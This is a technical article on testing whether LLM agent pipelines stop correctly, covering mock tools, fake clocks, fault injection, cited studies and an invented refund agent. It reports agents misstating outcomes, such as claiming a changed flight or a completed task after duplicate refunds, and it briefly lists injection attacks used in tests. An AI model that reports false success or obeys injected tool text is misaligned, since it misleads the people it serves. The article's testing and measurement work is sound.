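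Storing responses matters because a model may answer the same call differently the second time. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) describes a simulator that looks up similar past calls before it writes a new response. Snowglobe, a commercial simulator from Guardrails AI, is also designed to keep its answers consistent. According to Guardrails AI, the developer marks each tool function with a small wrapper. In normal use the wrapper does nothing, but during a simulation it sends the call to Snowglobe, which generates a response.

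In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) used Snowglobe to test customer-service agents at Nubank, a Brazilian bank. One of their rules is that a record shouldn't change between two lookups unless something acted on it. This is sensible for most tools, but real payments move from "pending" to "paid" without anyone touching them. An agent that polls for that change could wait for ever in the simulation. This is useful for testing whether a limit stops the agent, but misleading in a test where the agent should succeed.

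The Nubank results are good evidence that simulated tools can predict how well an agent serves customers. Across four deployed versions, scores from simulated conversations correlated highly with scores from real ones. The team also screened replacement models in more than 16,000 simulated conversations, and the one it chose raised the share of customers who needed no human help by 8.82 percentage points in a live trial. However, four versions is a small sample, and the scores measure quality of service, not whether the agent stops correctly. Snowglobe itself ends a conversation when the simulated customer succeeds, has no hope of succeeding or reaches a limit, so such an ending is not evidence that the agent's own stop logic works.

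In *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale*, Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee (2026) of SAP replaced whole agents with mocks. Their orchestrators chose among as many as 200 specialist agents, and running that many production agents would have been too expensive and hard to control. Each mock agent makes a single model call, with its role, the scenario and the correct data in the instructions. It releases the data only if the request identifies the right order, machine or customer, and otherwise politely refuses, so the orchestrator must collect identifiers in the right sequence. The refusal is relevant to testing whether a pipeline stops because it arrives as ordinary text with no error code. Code that counts only errors will record a series of successful calls, and a planner could keep rewording a hopeless request until it reaches the step limit.

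The language model also enforces the identity check, so it could let a wrong request through. A line of ordinary code would be more dependable. Similarly, the simulator in *Environment simulation for evaluations*, from Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), accepts a random seed for its injected failures, but the seed doesn't guarantee that a model will write the same text in the other responses.

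When a model simulates tools from documentation alone, it is weakest at reproducing errors. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compares simulated and real versions of 14 tools from Lark, a workplace app, on 50 recorded interactions, half of them failures. A simulator based only on documentation returned generic error messages instead of Lark's specific error codes. This is a serious defect for testing stop logic, which often uses the code to decide whether to retry.

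### Which parts to keep real

Developers disagree about whether to replace the model or the tools. In *Mock the LLM, Keep the Tools Real*, Phoenix argues for scripting only the model's decisions. Phoenix had built a program that produces slideshows, and a test with a live model took ninety seconds and cost money. Replacing both the model and the tools made the tests fast, but they would still have passed if the rendering tool had broken. With a scripted model and real tools, each test takes tens of milliseconds and writes actual image files. If one tool is too slow or expensive, the script can supply its output, and the test checks that output against the tool's schema.

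The argument is strong for finding broken tools, but Phoenix's design would miss an endless loop. The fake client receives a list of tool calls and runs them in order until the list ends. In production, the real client would keep calling the model for the next step. The stand-in therefore replaces the loop that might fail to stop with one that always stops. To catch an endless loop, a scripted planner has to return one reply at a time and let the orchestrator determine whether to continue.

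Keeping the model and replacing the tools is useful for testing the model's judgment. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at BMW that investigates cloud outages. Breaking a test account in a different way for each case would have been slow, so the developers wrote the tool results by hand and checked whether the agent found the cause they had planted. The drawbacks are that results vary between runs and each run costs money.

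Tests with a real model also show that an agent can reach an ending without doing the job properly. In the tests by Laskar and colleagues, a small model, Ministral-8B, passed automatic checks that it had used the required tools and that the conversation had ended in 87% of conversations. Five language models acting as judges, which also considered whether it had done the job properly, passed it in only 11% on average.

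Replacing both the planner and the tools gives the fastest and most repeatable tests, but Kohl and colleagues warn that a test with every component mocked reveals little about how the components work together. That objection is weaker for tests of halting, because the orchestrator, which is the component under test, still runs for real, and only stand-ins can make the planner and the payment tool misbehave at the same moment. A sensible suite would replace both in most tests of stop logic and use real tools in a smaller number.

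A few runs would also use a real model. *ADK Arena* (2026), a benchmark of toolkits for building agents, runs each generated agent against a real model because some faults appear only then, such as parameters the model doesn't support or replies in an unexpected format. It also passes an agent that is still running after 45 seconds if the agent has called the model, because agent loops often take longer than that, but this rule would be a mistake in a test of stopping.

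The choice can change during a run. The framework from Kohl and colleagues lets a tester script the start of a conversation and then hand over to the real model. For the invoice agent, a script could run through seven steps and two failed payments, and the real model could take over with one step left. Reaching that point with a live model alone would take many attempts.

### Making repeated runs identical

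People soon stop trusting a test that fails once in twenty runs. Even with scripted planners and tools that return fixed responses, runs can differ because of the current time, random numbers and the order in which parallel calls finish.

A fake clock deals with the time. The orchestrator asks a clock object for the time and for every wait, and the test supplies one that jumps forward:

```
class FakeClock:
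    def __init__(self):
        self.now = 0
    def time(self):
        return self.now
    def sleep(self, seconds):
        self.now += seconds
```

With a fake clock, a test can reach a ten-minute deadline in milliseconds. But the clock advances only when something sleeps. If the planner and tools answer instantly, an endless loop can make a million requests at time zero and never reach the deadline, so the stand-ins should take up simulated time. In Joshi's scripts, each reply takes 500 milliseconds by default, so a loop with no step limit would reach a ten-minute deadline after about 1,200 requests. The test also needs a timeout on the real clock, in case the fake one doesn't advance.

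Every part of the program has to use the same clock. A library that reads the system time directly won't use the fake clock, and neither will a local server running as a separate process. So Joshi's scripted faults replace the network call inside the orchestrator's own process, where the fake clock also controls timers and dates. The fake clock can also hide problems. Crewroom's unit tests passed while the installed application was wrong, partly because the tests skipped a wait that users had to sit through.

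Orchestrators usually randomize the wait between retries so that many clients don't all retry at once. If the wait is 8 × (0.5 + r) seconds, where r is a random number between 0 and 1, it can last from 4 to 12 seconds. Joshi fixes every random number at one half, which would make this wait 8 seconds. That makes runs comparable but tests only the middle of the range. A run with r close to 1 is worth adding because the longest waits are the most likely to run past a deadline.

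If the planner requests the invoice and the purchase order in parallel, either result may arrive first, so a log in order of arrival can differ between runs that behaved identically. The test should match each result to its request by call id and compare the results in the order of the requests. Writing the ids into the script, as in the examples above, helps because LangChain's `fakeModel` generates a unique id whenever the tester leaves one out, and that id may change from run to run.

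Some tests need two events to happen in a particular order, such as a stop command that arrives during a payment. Sleeping for a second before sending the command is unreliable because the payment may not have started. Joshi's local server holds a reply until the test opens a named gate. A mock payment tool can work the same way. It signals that it has started and waits. The test then sends the stop command before letting the payment finish.

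Smaller differences remain, including temporary file paths, process numbers, and dates that change at midnight in one time zone before another. Joshi gives each test a fresh folder and one fixed time zone, and replaces the other changing values with constants before comparing records. Joshi advises running each scenario three to five times, including across midnight, and requiring identical records. In Crewroom, three runs of the scripted faults matched, as did ten runs of each parallel scenario. All the recorded tests together take about four minutes, short enough to run after every change.

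## Choosing and injecting failures

Mock components fail on request, so the tester has to choose the failures and decide in advance how the pipeline should respond to each one. No single rule works for all of them, because the correct response depends on the failure. AgentBreak, a program that injects faults between an agent and its model provider or tools, gives the agent 5 points for recovering. The agent loses 10 points for a suspected loop, such as twenty identical retries, and 12 for giving up after one failure. Those scores may suit an overloaded server, but an agent should give up after one failure if the password has been revoked.

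### Faults and expected responses

The possible responses are to retry, switch to another route, ask a person or halt. For the invoice agent, whose specification allows 3 attempts per tool failure, the choices might be:

| Fault | Example | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | `get_invoice` never answers | Retry, up to 3 attempts in total, then halt. For `pay_invoice`, first check whether the payment went through |
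| Refused connection | The call fails at once and the tool never runs | Wait and retry, switch to a backup server if there is one, then halt |
| Rate limit | An error with an instruction to wait 20 seconds | Wait that long and retry. If the wait would pass the deadline, switch or halt |
| Permission denied | Every call returns a "forbidden" error | Ask a person, without retrying or trying another route |
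| Malformed result | The amount field contains a list | Retry a read once, then halt |
| Truncated result | The purchase order has 3 of its 6 lines and no error | Fetch the rest or ask a person, and don't pay |
| False success | `pay_invoice` returns a receipt but no money moves | Look up the payment. If it is missing, ask a person |
| Silent planner | Empty replies, or no reply | Retry at most twice, switch to another model if there is one, then halt |
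| Lost message between agents | The checking agent's approval never arrives | Request it again once, then halt |
| Altered message between agents | The approval arrives without an invoice number | Reject it and request it again. If that fails, ask a person |

The response depends on the tool as well as the fault, since repeating a read is harmless and repeating a payment may not be.

Truncated results and false successes are hard to handle because they raise no error. A truncated read led to the false revenue total in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. If the response includes a line count or a total, ordinary code can detect missing lines before the planner sees the result.

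*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) injects a false success into a simulated airline. The injector blocks a change to a reservation but still returns "success", and only a later read of the reservation shows that the flight has not changed. In one run, the agent told the customer that the flight had changed and only then looked at the reservation. *SSCBench* also injects three faults that alter a value the agent reads. Across all four faults, the agent relied on the false information in 44 runs where contrary evidence also appeared at some point. In 27 of those runs, the evidence appeared only after the agent had first used the false information. It therefore seems safer for the orchestrator to look up the payment itself before it records "finished" than to rely on the planner to check in time.

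### The settings of an injection

A test must specify each fault's target, timing and duration, and a fault can occur alone or with others. The target is usually a tool name, sometimes narrowed to certain arguments, such as invoice 4471. Adding a call number makes the target more precise, but "the third call to `pay_invoice`" can mean the planner's third request or the orchestrator's third attempt at one request, so the test should define which it counts.

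The timing of a fault also includes whether it occurs before or after the tool does its work. If a call times out after a payment goes through, the invoice is already paid, and a retry could pay it again. The `Timeout` effect described in *Chaos Testing*, the guide to the Strands Agents toolkit's fault injector, cancels the call before the tool runs, so it is useful for testing the error message but can't reveal a double payment.

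How long a fault lasts determines whether retrying helps. A transient fault clears after one or more attempts, and a persistent one recurs on every attempt. With a limit of three attempts, the run should end in "finished" if the fault lasts for two attempts and in "tool failed" if it lasts for three. Running both tests catches a limit that is off by one in either direction. An intermittent fault, which comes and goes, helps find a failure counter that wrongly resets after each success.

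The effect of an injected delay depends on its length relative to the pipeline's timeouts. The MCP-Injector experiments used a 30-second delay because the connection timed out at 60 seconds, and a delay longer than that would have caused a timeout, which is a different fault. Testing the timeout itself requires one delay shorter than the timeout and one longer.

Strands Agents recommends starting with faults in single tools. If a later test with several faults fails, the earlier results help identify which fault is responsible.

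### A layer between the agent and its tools

All these settings can go in a small layer that the orchestrator calls instead of calling the tools directly:

```
class FaultLayer:
    def __init__(self, tools, rules):
        self.tools, self.rules = tools, rules
        self.calls, self.fired = Counter(), []

    def call(self, name, **args):
        self.calls[name] += 1
        n = self.calls[name]
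        for rule in self.rules:
            if rule.tool == name and rule.first <= n <= rule.last:
                self.fired.append((name, n))
                return rule.fault(self.tools[name], args)
        return self.tools[name](**args)

def refused(tool, args):
    raise ConnectionRefusedError()

def reply_lost(tool, args):
    tool(**args)
    raise TimeoutError()
```

`Rule("pay_invoice", first=1, last=2, fault=refused)` makes the first two attempts fail and lets the third proceed. With `reply_lost`, the tool does its work before the error, so a fake payment service would show whether the agent paid twice. Neither `refused` nor `reply_lost` tests whether the orchestrator has a timeout, because both return control immediately. That test needs a third function that never returns.

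*ChaosLLM* (Iannillo, 2025) describes a layer of this kind for LangChain agents. It wraps the point where the model's chosen action becomes a call to the tool's `run()` method, so the agent's loop, its prompts and the tools' code stay the same. For each call, the layer can raise an error immediately, delay the result, never return, or run the tool and alter its output. It can alter the output by shifting a number slightly or by garbling the whole answer.

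Iannillo tested agents based on three OpenAI models, all now superseded, on five small tasks such as splitting a restaurant bill. Each combination of task, model and fault ran three times, for a total of 225 runs, and the faults were persistent. The agents gave the correct answer in this many of the 45 runs per fault:

| Fault | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Slow tool | 45 |
| Garbled result | 37 |
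| Unreachable tool | 31 |
| Subtly wrong result | 20 |
| Tool that never returns | 15 |

The last row is the most relevant to stopping. The experiment's 60-second cap ended 28 of that row's 45 runs, and without it the agent would presumably have waited forever. In the 15 correct runs, the agent worked out the answer by itself and never called the blocked tool, so those runs are not evidence that it can cope with a tool that hangs.

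Subtly wrong results are more a problem of honesty and checking than of halting. Of the 45 runs, 24 ended with a wrong answer and no warning, according to the paper's results table (its text gives 26).

### Which faults agents handled worst

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, July 2026) tested a wider range of faults. AgentCheck first runs an agent with working tools and records every tool response. It then repeats the task with the recorded responses, changing one that the tester selects by tool and call number. If the agent takes a new path after the fault, its later calls go to the real tools, so the tester should use an isolated or read-only installation. Since the task, the tools and the other recorded responses are the same, the fault is the likely cause of any difference between the runs.

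The suite has twelve fault types with ten scenarios each:

- Tool errors: a timeout, a server error, a denied permission, and a renamed or missing field.
- Bad data: an outdated value, a contradiction between two tools, an answer to a different question, and an empty result with no error.
- Attacks: a hidden instruction in a result, a poisoned tool description, a fabricated fact, and an instruction to send data to an outside address.

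Fixed rules decide whether the agent passes. After a timeout, for instance, it must acknowledge the failure and not invent a result. After an empty result, it must not treat the lack of data as a negative answer. Five configurations took the test, each with a cap of ten steps:

| Agent | Tool errors (of 40) | Bad data (of 40) | Attacks (of 40) | Total (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39 | 29 | 37 | 105 |
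| Gemini 2.5 Flash, direct tool calls | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reason-then-act loop | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 | 35 | 89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26 | 13 | 38 | 77 |

The agents passed 92% of both the tool-error scenarios and the attacks, but only 48% of the bad-data scenarios. Empty results were the hardest, with an average of 4.2 passes out of 10. In one scenario with outdated data, a user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure. Three of the five agents presented it as current, although the response included the year.

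A failed lookup that returns an empty list is a serious fault for the invoice agent. If the agent checks the payment history after a payment times out and reads the empty list as "not paid", it will pay again.

The direction of the gap is more certain than its size. Mazumder and Lia wrote all 40 bad-data scenarios themselves but adapted 36 of the 40 tool-error scenarios from another benchmark, so the bad-data scenarios may be harder. Most of the models are also well behind the current frontier. But ChaosLLM's results show a gap in the same direction, with subtly wrong values causing far more errors than garbled ones.

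Mazumder and Lia also tried repairs on the Llama agent. A wrapper that repeats failed calls raised its passes on timeouts from 3 to 10 out of 10, but its passes on outdated data fell from 4 to 3. Passes on denied permissions also rose from 3 to 10, but probably because AgentCheck changes a single call, so the second attempt received the real response. A real refusal would persist, so injected faults have to last as long as the real ones would, or agents will pass by using retries that can't work in production. The Llama agent without repairs passed 77 scenarios in the main comparison and 72 in this experiment, so small differences in these scores mean little.

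### A fault mix taken from bug reports

AgentCheck has ten scenarios for every fault, however common it is. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (October 2026) instead bases the mix of faults in MCP-Injector on problems that developers reported. The researchers collected issues and pull requests from 1,774 public repositories of MCP tool servers and kept 57,240 discussion threads after filtering. GPT-4o classified each thread by the type of failure and its persistence. Two researchers checked a sample of 117 threads and agreed closely with each other.

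Most of the threads didn't describe a failure. The mix comes from the 13,824 that described one with a clear type and persistence. Of these, 71.2% involved an explicit error, 19.1% involved wrong or invalid content, and 9.7% involved a delay or no reply. The failures were permanent in 91.3% of cases, intermittent in 8.0% and transient in 0.75%. Few people file a bug report about a brief interruption, so these figures are not the rates at which tools fail in use, which is why the paper calls the mix a stress profile.

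The experiment used two open-weight models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which have about 20 and 120 billion parameters. Each ran in three harnesses: LangChain, the OpenAI Agents SDK, and a plan-and-execute loop from the MCP-Bench benchmark. Every model and harness pair ran 25 tasks with three random seeds under three conditions (no injector, an injector that changed nothing, and an injector with the fault mix), which made 1,350 runs in total. A language model scored the answers.

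With faults, the average task completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Yet 420 of the 450 runs with the fault mix still ended normally, and nearly all of the other 30 reached the 3,000-second time limit. A test that checked only whether a run ended normally would therefore have passed over 90% of these runs.

Model size made no detectable difference to how much of its fault-free score a model kept under faults. The larger model kept an estimated 0.9 percentage points less than the smaller one (95% confidence interval for the difference −39 to +37). That interval includes improvements large enough to be useful, and both models come from one family, so the result doesn't show that size never helps. The larger model also finished slightly fewer runs under faults (91.1% against 95.6%), but this difference could be due to chance.

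The harness may matter more, but the evidence is only suggestive. After a failed call, the MCP-Bench loop tried a different tool 68% of the time. The LangChain and OpenAI agents more often stopped calling tools and answered (44% and 49% of the time). LangChain's scores fell the least, but its agents also made fewer calls than the MCP-Bench loop and so met fewer faults.

In the readable reasoning, which came from the larger model in the MCP-Bench loop, the model never distinguished permanent failures from temporary ones. It typically guessed that its parameters were wrong and tried a variation. In 38 runs across the experiment, an agent called the same failing tool at least three times in a row, and the longest streak was 12. Most such retries are wasted when 91% of the faults in the mix are permanent. This is a good reason to keep the retry budget in the orchestrator, where the planner can't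 extend it by changing an argument.

Wrong content also made runs longer. When a permanent fault replaced words in every result, the injector logged an average of 7.5 faulty calls per run, compared with 4.2 when every call returned an explicit error. A suite that injects only explicit errors may therefore underestimate how many steps a failing run can take and how much it can cost.

### Messages between agents

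When several agents share a task, the messages between them can fail too. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes an injector that can delay, drop or shorten messages and target one sender, receiver or phase of the work. In ChatDev, a group of agents that writes software, delaying one message by a second lengthened runs by an average of 59 seconds. The median was under 7 seconds, so a few very long runs account for much of the average, and some of the increase may be ordinary variation between runs. Even so, a deadline that allows only for the injected delay could be too short.

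*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied message faults in more than 29,000 runs across 100 tasks and three models. In the main experiment, the injector reached its target in 15,882 runs, and 80.2% of those runs failed the task. Faults that left a readable message were the hardest to notice. When a message arrived with part of its content missing, 76.2% of the failed runs had continued without any immediate sign of trouble, compared with none when the final evidence never arrived or missed its deadline. An orchestrator can detect a missing message with a timer, but it needs a list of each message's required fields to detect a missing field.

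The effect of a lost message depended on whether the agents could get the information again. In one set of website administration tasks, the injector dropped the result of a page visit in 110 runs. In 82 of those runs, the agent later received another table of data, and 74 of the 82 succeeded. The 28 runs in which it received no other table all failed. Losing the evidence at the final handoff also made runs fail in the same two workflows, because the agent had already finished browsing.

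A third workflow sent a copy of the evidence directly to the agent that made the final decision. It succeeded in 53.0% of runs with faults, compared with about 3% for the other two. The copy was sent before the injector could alter it, so this workflow has an advantage only when the fault doesn't also affect the direct route. Changing the workflow this way rescued 19% to 27% of failed runs, while changing the model rescued at most 4.5%.

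### Scripted and random injection

Many injectors choose faults at random. An example in AgentBreak's documentation delays each model call with probability 0.3, and *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies faults to tool calls at a level of 0.2. Random injection is easy to set up but a poor way to test a particular limit.

Suppose each call fails independently with probability 0.3, and the pipeline should halt after five consecutive failures. The probability that all five calls in one attempt fail is

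0.3⁵ = 0.00243

The probability that *n* such attempts all miss the limit is (1 − 0.00243)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of reaching it at least once, this must fall to 0.05:

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99757 ≈ 1,230

With random failures, the tester needs about 1,230 five-call runs to reach the limit, while a script that makes calls 1 to 5 fail reaches it in one. With eight calls per run, about 400 runs are enough, because the streak of failures can start at several points. At a failure probability of 0.2, the tester needs about 9,400 five-call runs.

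A good test reaches the limit and also checks that four failures followed by a success don't halt the run. That second sequence has a probability of only 0.3⁴ × 0.7 = 0.00567, so a random suite may pass without ever trying either case.

In a real outage, one failed call makes the next failure more likely, so this arithmetic doesn't apply. MCP-Injector allows for this with permanent faults, which continue on every later call once they begin, so a single run can reach any limit on consecutive failures. But its random mix rarely tests faults that clear. Only 9 of the 1,905 faults it applied were transient or intermittent, which is too few to show how agents handle them, and nine scripted runs could have produced as many.

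Older research on distributed systems also supports aiming injected failures at particular error handlers. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined 198 user-reported failures in five widely used data systems, including Cassandra, Redis and Hadoop's file system. Forty-eight were catastrophic, meaning they affected all or most users. In 92% of these, the software had detected a non-fatal error and then handled it wrongly.

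Many of the error handlers contained obvious mistakes. One in Hadoop MapReduce contained only a log message and a "TODO" comment, so a rare restart left jobs hanging on a cluster of 4,000 machines. Yuan and colleagues estimated that simple tests of the error-handling code could have prevented 58% of the catastrophic failures. Hadoop's developers already had a framework for injecting errors, so the Hadoop bugs in the study were probably ones it had missed. The researchers suggested starting from each handler and working backwards to a test that triggers it, which they thought might be more effective than random injection. For an agent pipeline, that means scripting at least one fault for every error exit on the list.

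### What random and combined faults add

The same study shows the limits of scripts that inject only one fault each. Of the 198 failures, 77% took more than one event to cause, and the order of events mattered in 88% of those. The individual events were often ordinary, such as writing a file or adding a machine. Agent pipelines can fail in the same way, though the proportions may well differ.

For the invoice agent, one such sequence starts when a payment goes through but its reply is lost. The orchestrator correctly checks the payment history, but that lookup fails too. It can't confirm whether the invoice was paid, so it should halt and ask a person. An orchestrator could pass separate tests of the two faults and still pay the invoice twice in this case. The order of the faults also matters, because if the lookup fails before any payment, the run can end as "tool failed".

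A tester who thinks of this sequence can script it, but there are many sequences that nobody thinks of. The table of faults lists seven that affect tools. With three tools, that gives 21 single-fault tests but 147 pairs of faults in different tools, before considering the order or the call number. Random injection can sample from these combinations with little compute when the planner and tools are stand-ins. It is also somewhat encouraging that 90% of the failures Yuan and colleagues studied needed no more than three events.

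*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) derives the random seed for each possible fault from the task, the trial, the step number and other inputs. With a scripted planner, repeating a run with the same seeds should reproduce the whole failure. A real model may make different calls the second time and trigger different faults, so the log of injected faults is more useful than the seed alone. Once a random run exposes a bug, the tester can copy the injected faults into a script and keep it as a permanent test.

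A sensible approach is to script every limit and error exit, along with the few combinations that could cost money, and run random injection overnight to look for the rest.

### Confirming that the fault fired

A test of failure handling can pass because the planned failure was never injected. The injection rule may contain a misspelled tool name, the planner may never call the target tool, or the run may end before the call that was chosen to fail. In the MCP-Injector experiment, 55 of the 450 runs meant to have faults received none.

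The risk is greatest in tests of recovery. If a test expects "tool failed" and no fault occurs, the run ends as "finished" and the test fails, which alerts the tester. But if the test expects the orchestrator to retry twice and finish, a run without any fault also ends as "finished" and the test passes. The fault layer above keeps a list for this reason, and the test can check it:

```
assert layer.fired == [("pay_invoice", 1), ("pay_invoice", 2)]
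```

Comparing the whole list also catches extra faults. With a persistent fault and a budget of 3 attempts, the list should have exactly three entries, and a fourth means the orchestrator retried too often. In a larger system, the injector can mark the fault in the ordinary record of the run, as Seyedghorban and colleagues' injector does.

An entry in the layer's list proves only that the layer applied the rule. He et al. count a fault as triggered only if the faulty result also reaches the agent. If the planner should handle the fault, the test can look for the faulty result in the conversations that the scripted planner saved. If the orchestrator should handle it by retrying, the faulty result may never reach the planner, so checking the layer's list is enough.

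The fault must also change something. Truncating a six-line result to ten lines does nothing. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) includes a fault that redirects a call to the wrong tool, and the injector must choose one that behaves differently from the intended tool. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* describes a self-test that ran before the experiment. On every task, it checked that runs without a planned fault had none, that each planned fault fired exactly once and no earlier than its target step, and that a corrupted value differed from the original but kept its type.

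## Deciding whether the pipeline halted correctly: a worked example

After an injected fault fires, the test has to determine how the run ended. The weakest check is whether the orchestrator's `run` function returned, because it also returns when the agent has refunded a customer twice or given up at the first error.

A return also doesn't prove that the work has stopped. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six agent frameworks with small programs that use no model and log when each action takes effect. In all six, a tool call could still take effect after the caller had received confirmation of a cancellation. When Joshi pressed Ctrl-C four seconds into a 30-second command, Crewroom immediately reported the command as "aborted before completion", but the command ran to its end. The program then exited with code 0, which conventionally means success. A run that streams its output can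 also return early, so OpenAI advises waiting for the stream to finish before treating the run as settled.

The agent's own report is no better as evidence. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) gave language models tasks such as billing customers, injected faults into the simulated services, and compared each run with a ledger of what the services had done. In the main experiment, 1,279 runs repeated an action that should have happened once, and the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of those runs.

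### What to check after a run

A test of halting should check five things:

- The log holds exactly one end reason, and it is the right one.
- The planner and each tool received exactly the expected number of calls.
- No planner request or tool call began after the run ended or accepted a stop command.
- The outside world is in the right state, for example with one refund and no email.
- The message to the user is true.

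The first check is easiest in a framework that reports why a run ended. Strands Agents, for instance, reports different reasons for a cancellation, an exhausted turn budget and an exhausted token budget. If a framework raises an exception instead, the orchestrator has to convert it into an end reason.

The counts should be exact because a run that quit after one planner request would also pass a check for "at most 8 planner requests". In *Test Doubles*, a chapter on testing at Google, Trenk and Bly generally prefer to check the resulting state, since a call count shows only what the code tried to do. They accept counts where the number or sequence of calls matters, mainly for functions that change something. Tests of halting should also count reads, because a thousand repeated lookups would leave an order unchanged and only the count would reveal them.

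One function can make the first three checks:

```
def check_halt(log, calls, reason, **expected):
    ends = [e for e in log if e.kind == "end"]
    assert [e.reason for e in ends] == [reason]
    starts = [e for e in log if e.kind == "start"]
    assert Counter(e.name for e in starts) == calls == Counter(expected)
    cutoff = min(e.seq for e in log if e.kind in ("stop", "end"))
    assert all(e.seq < cutoff for e in starts)
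```

The orchestrator writes a numbered entry in `log` for every start, stop and end. The mock components keep their own totals in `calls`, so the two counts differ if a call bypassed the log.

The test shouldn't call this function as soon as `run` returns, or it will miss a refund that starts a second later. It should first advance the fake clock a few minutes and let any background work finish. Li does the same, and completes every request still in progress before grading a run.

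### An invented refund agent

The following agent is invented, and so are its numbers. A customer paid $80 for order 1182 and is owed $30 for a damaged lamp. The agent has three tools: `lookup_order`, `issue_refund` and `send_email`. Its stop specification has four rules:

- A run has at most 8 steps.
- A run allows at most 3 failed attempts per tool, and the third ends it. The orchestrator never retries a tool by itself. Each failed attempt goes back to the planner, so a retry costs a step.
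- A run ends 60 seconds after it starts.
- A refund with an unknown outcome goes to a person at once.

Each planner reply and each tool call takes one simulated second unless a test sets a different duration. If one reply contains several tool calls, the orchestrator runs them in order. In a normal run, the pipeline looks up the order, issues the refund, sends an email and gives a final answer, which takes 4 steps and 7 seconds.

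| Test | Planner requests | Lookups | Refund calls | Emails | Refunds in the ledger | End reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner always looks up the order | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | None | Step limit |
| The lookup always fails | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | None | Tool failed |
| The refund goes through, then times out | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | One, $30 | Needs a person |
| A stop arrives during the refund, with an email queued | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | One, $30 | Stopped by user |
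| The planner never replies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None | Time limit, at 60 s |
| The lookup fails once, then works | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | One, $30 | Finished |

### Endless lookups and a broken lookup

For the step limit, the scripted planner requests `lookup_order` every time and never gives an answer. The test ends with these lines:

```
check_halt(log, calls, "step limit", planner=8, lookup_order=8)
assert bank.refunds == []
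assert message == "Stopped after 8 steps. Order 1182 has no refund yet."
```

Specifying "8 lookups" means deciding that the orchestrator should make the eighth, even though it is useless because the planner will never see its result. Another orchestrator might reasonably skip it and make 7, so the specification has to include the exact count.

The test also depends on the simulated times being short enough for the run to end before the deadline. This run ends after 16 seconds, well before it. If each planner reply and each lookup took 5 seconds, 8 steps would take 80 seconds, so even a correct orchestrator would end the run as "time limit" and fail the test.

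When the lookup always fails, the run should end after the third failure, without a fourth planner request. As before, the scripted planner must never end the run itself.

The limit applies to the total number of failures in the run, whether or not they are consecutive. A second version of the test makes lookups 1, 3 and 5 fail and lets 2 and 4 succeed. A correct orchestrator ends the run as "tool failed" after 5 lookups. An orchestrator that resets its count after each success would continue to the step limit.

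### A refund that may or may not have happened

When `issue_refund` times out, the orchestrator can't determine whether the money moved. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* says to treat the outcome as unknown after a lost connection or a 500 error, a server's generic report of an internal failure. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) makes "outcome unknown" a separate state that lasts until a retry or a query with the same identifier establishes the outcome.

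The invented payment service doesn't accept such an identifier, so the specification requires that the case go to a person. The timeout therefore doesn't count as one of the 3 permitted failures or go back to the planner.

To test this rule, the scripted planner has to do the wrong thing whenever the orchestrator lets it:

```
def insists(n, messages):
    if n == 1:
        return call("c1", "lookup_order", order=1182)
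    if "receipt" in last_result(messages):
        return answer("Order 1182 is refunded.")
    return call(f"c{n}", "issue_refund", order=1182, amount=30)
```

Suppose a developer has treated the timeout as an ordinary failure, so the orchestrator passes it back to this planner, which requests the refund again. Whether the test notices depends on the stand-in for the payment service. A stub might raise a timeout on every call and do nothing else. A fake might keep a ledger, pay the first refund and then lose the reply. The same faulty orchestrator produces these results:

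| | Stub that only raises a timeout | Fake with a ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Refund calls | 3 | 2 |
| End reason | Tool failed | Finished |
| Money refunded | No record | $60 |

The results with the stub look correct. The tool failed three times, the run stopped at its limit, and nothing suggests that any money moved. A developer who believes that a timeout means the refund didn't happen will write a test that expects those numbers, and it will pass. A test with the stub could catch the bug by requiring exactly one refund call, but only if its author already knew that one was the right number. With the fake, the author only has to know that the customer should get $30.

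Trenk and Bly give a similar example, in which a payment test built from stubs can confirm only that the code called `pay`. They replace it with a test that asks the card server for the most recent charge and expects $500. That works for their purpose, but it would also pass after two charges of $500. A test for duplicates has to read the whole ledger:

```
class RefundService:
    def __init__(self, paid):
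        self.paid, self.refunds = paid, []

    def issue_refund(self, order, amount):
        done = sum(a for o, a in self.refunds if o == order)
        if done + amount > self.paid[order]:
            raise RefundRejected()
        self.refunds.append((order, amount))
        return f"receipt {len(self.refunds)}"
```

The ledger should be append-only. If an agent notices a duplicate payment and reverses it, the final balance is right, but the customer has still seen two payments. Li therefore counts such duplicates, which a check of the final state alone would miss.

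The refund amount also matters, and a refund of $30 from $80 leaves room for exactly one duplicate. According to Wix's *About Preventing Unintended Refunds*, a payment server rejects a repeated full refund, because the total can't exceed the original charge, but it pays a repeated partial refund twice. Stripe's *Create a refund* describes the same rule. If the test refunded the whole $80, a realistic fake would reject the second request and the ledger would show one refund, even though the orchestrator had the bug. A fake without the rule would report a double refund that the real service would have blocked.

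As with the invoice agent, the fake has to sit below any code that retries, or it will miss the repeats. Client libraries commonly retry timed-out requests by default. Li found that adding such retries reduced the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%.

### The same timeout with three different causes

The test above covers a refund that went through before the timeout. The pipeline also needs a test in which the refund request never arrived and one in which it is still on its way and will go through later. The orchestrator receives the same timeout in all three cases, so it should record the same end reason and send the same message, and only the ledger should differ.

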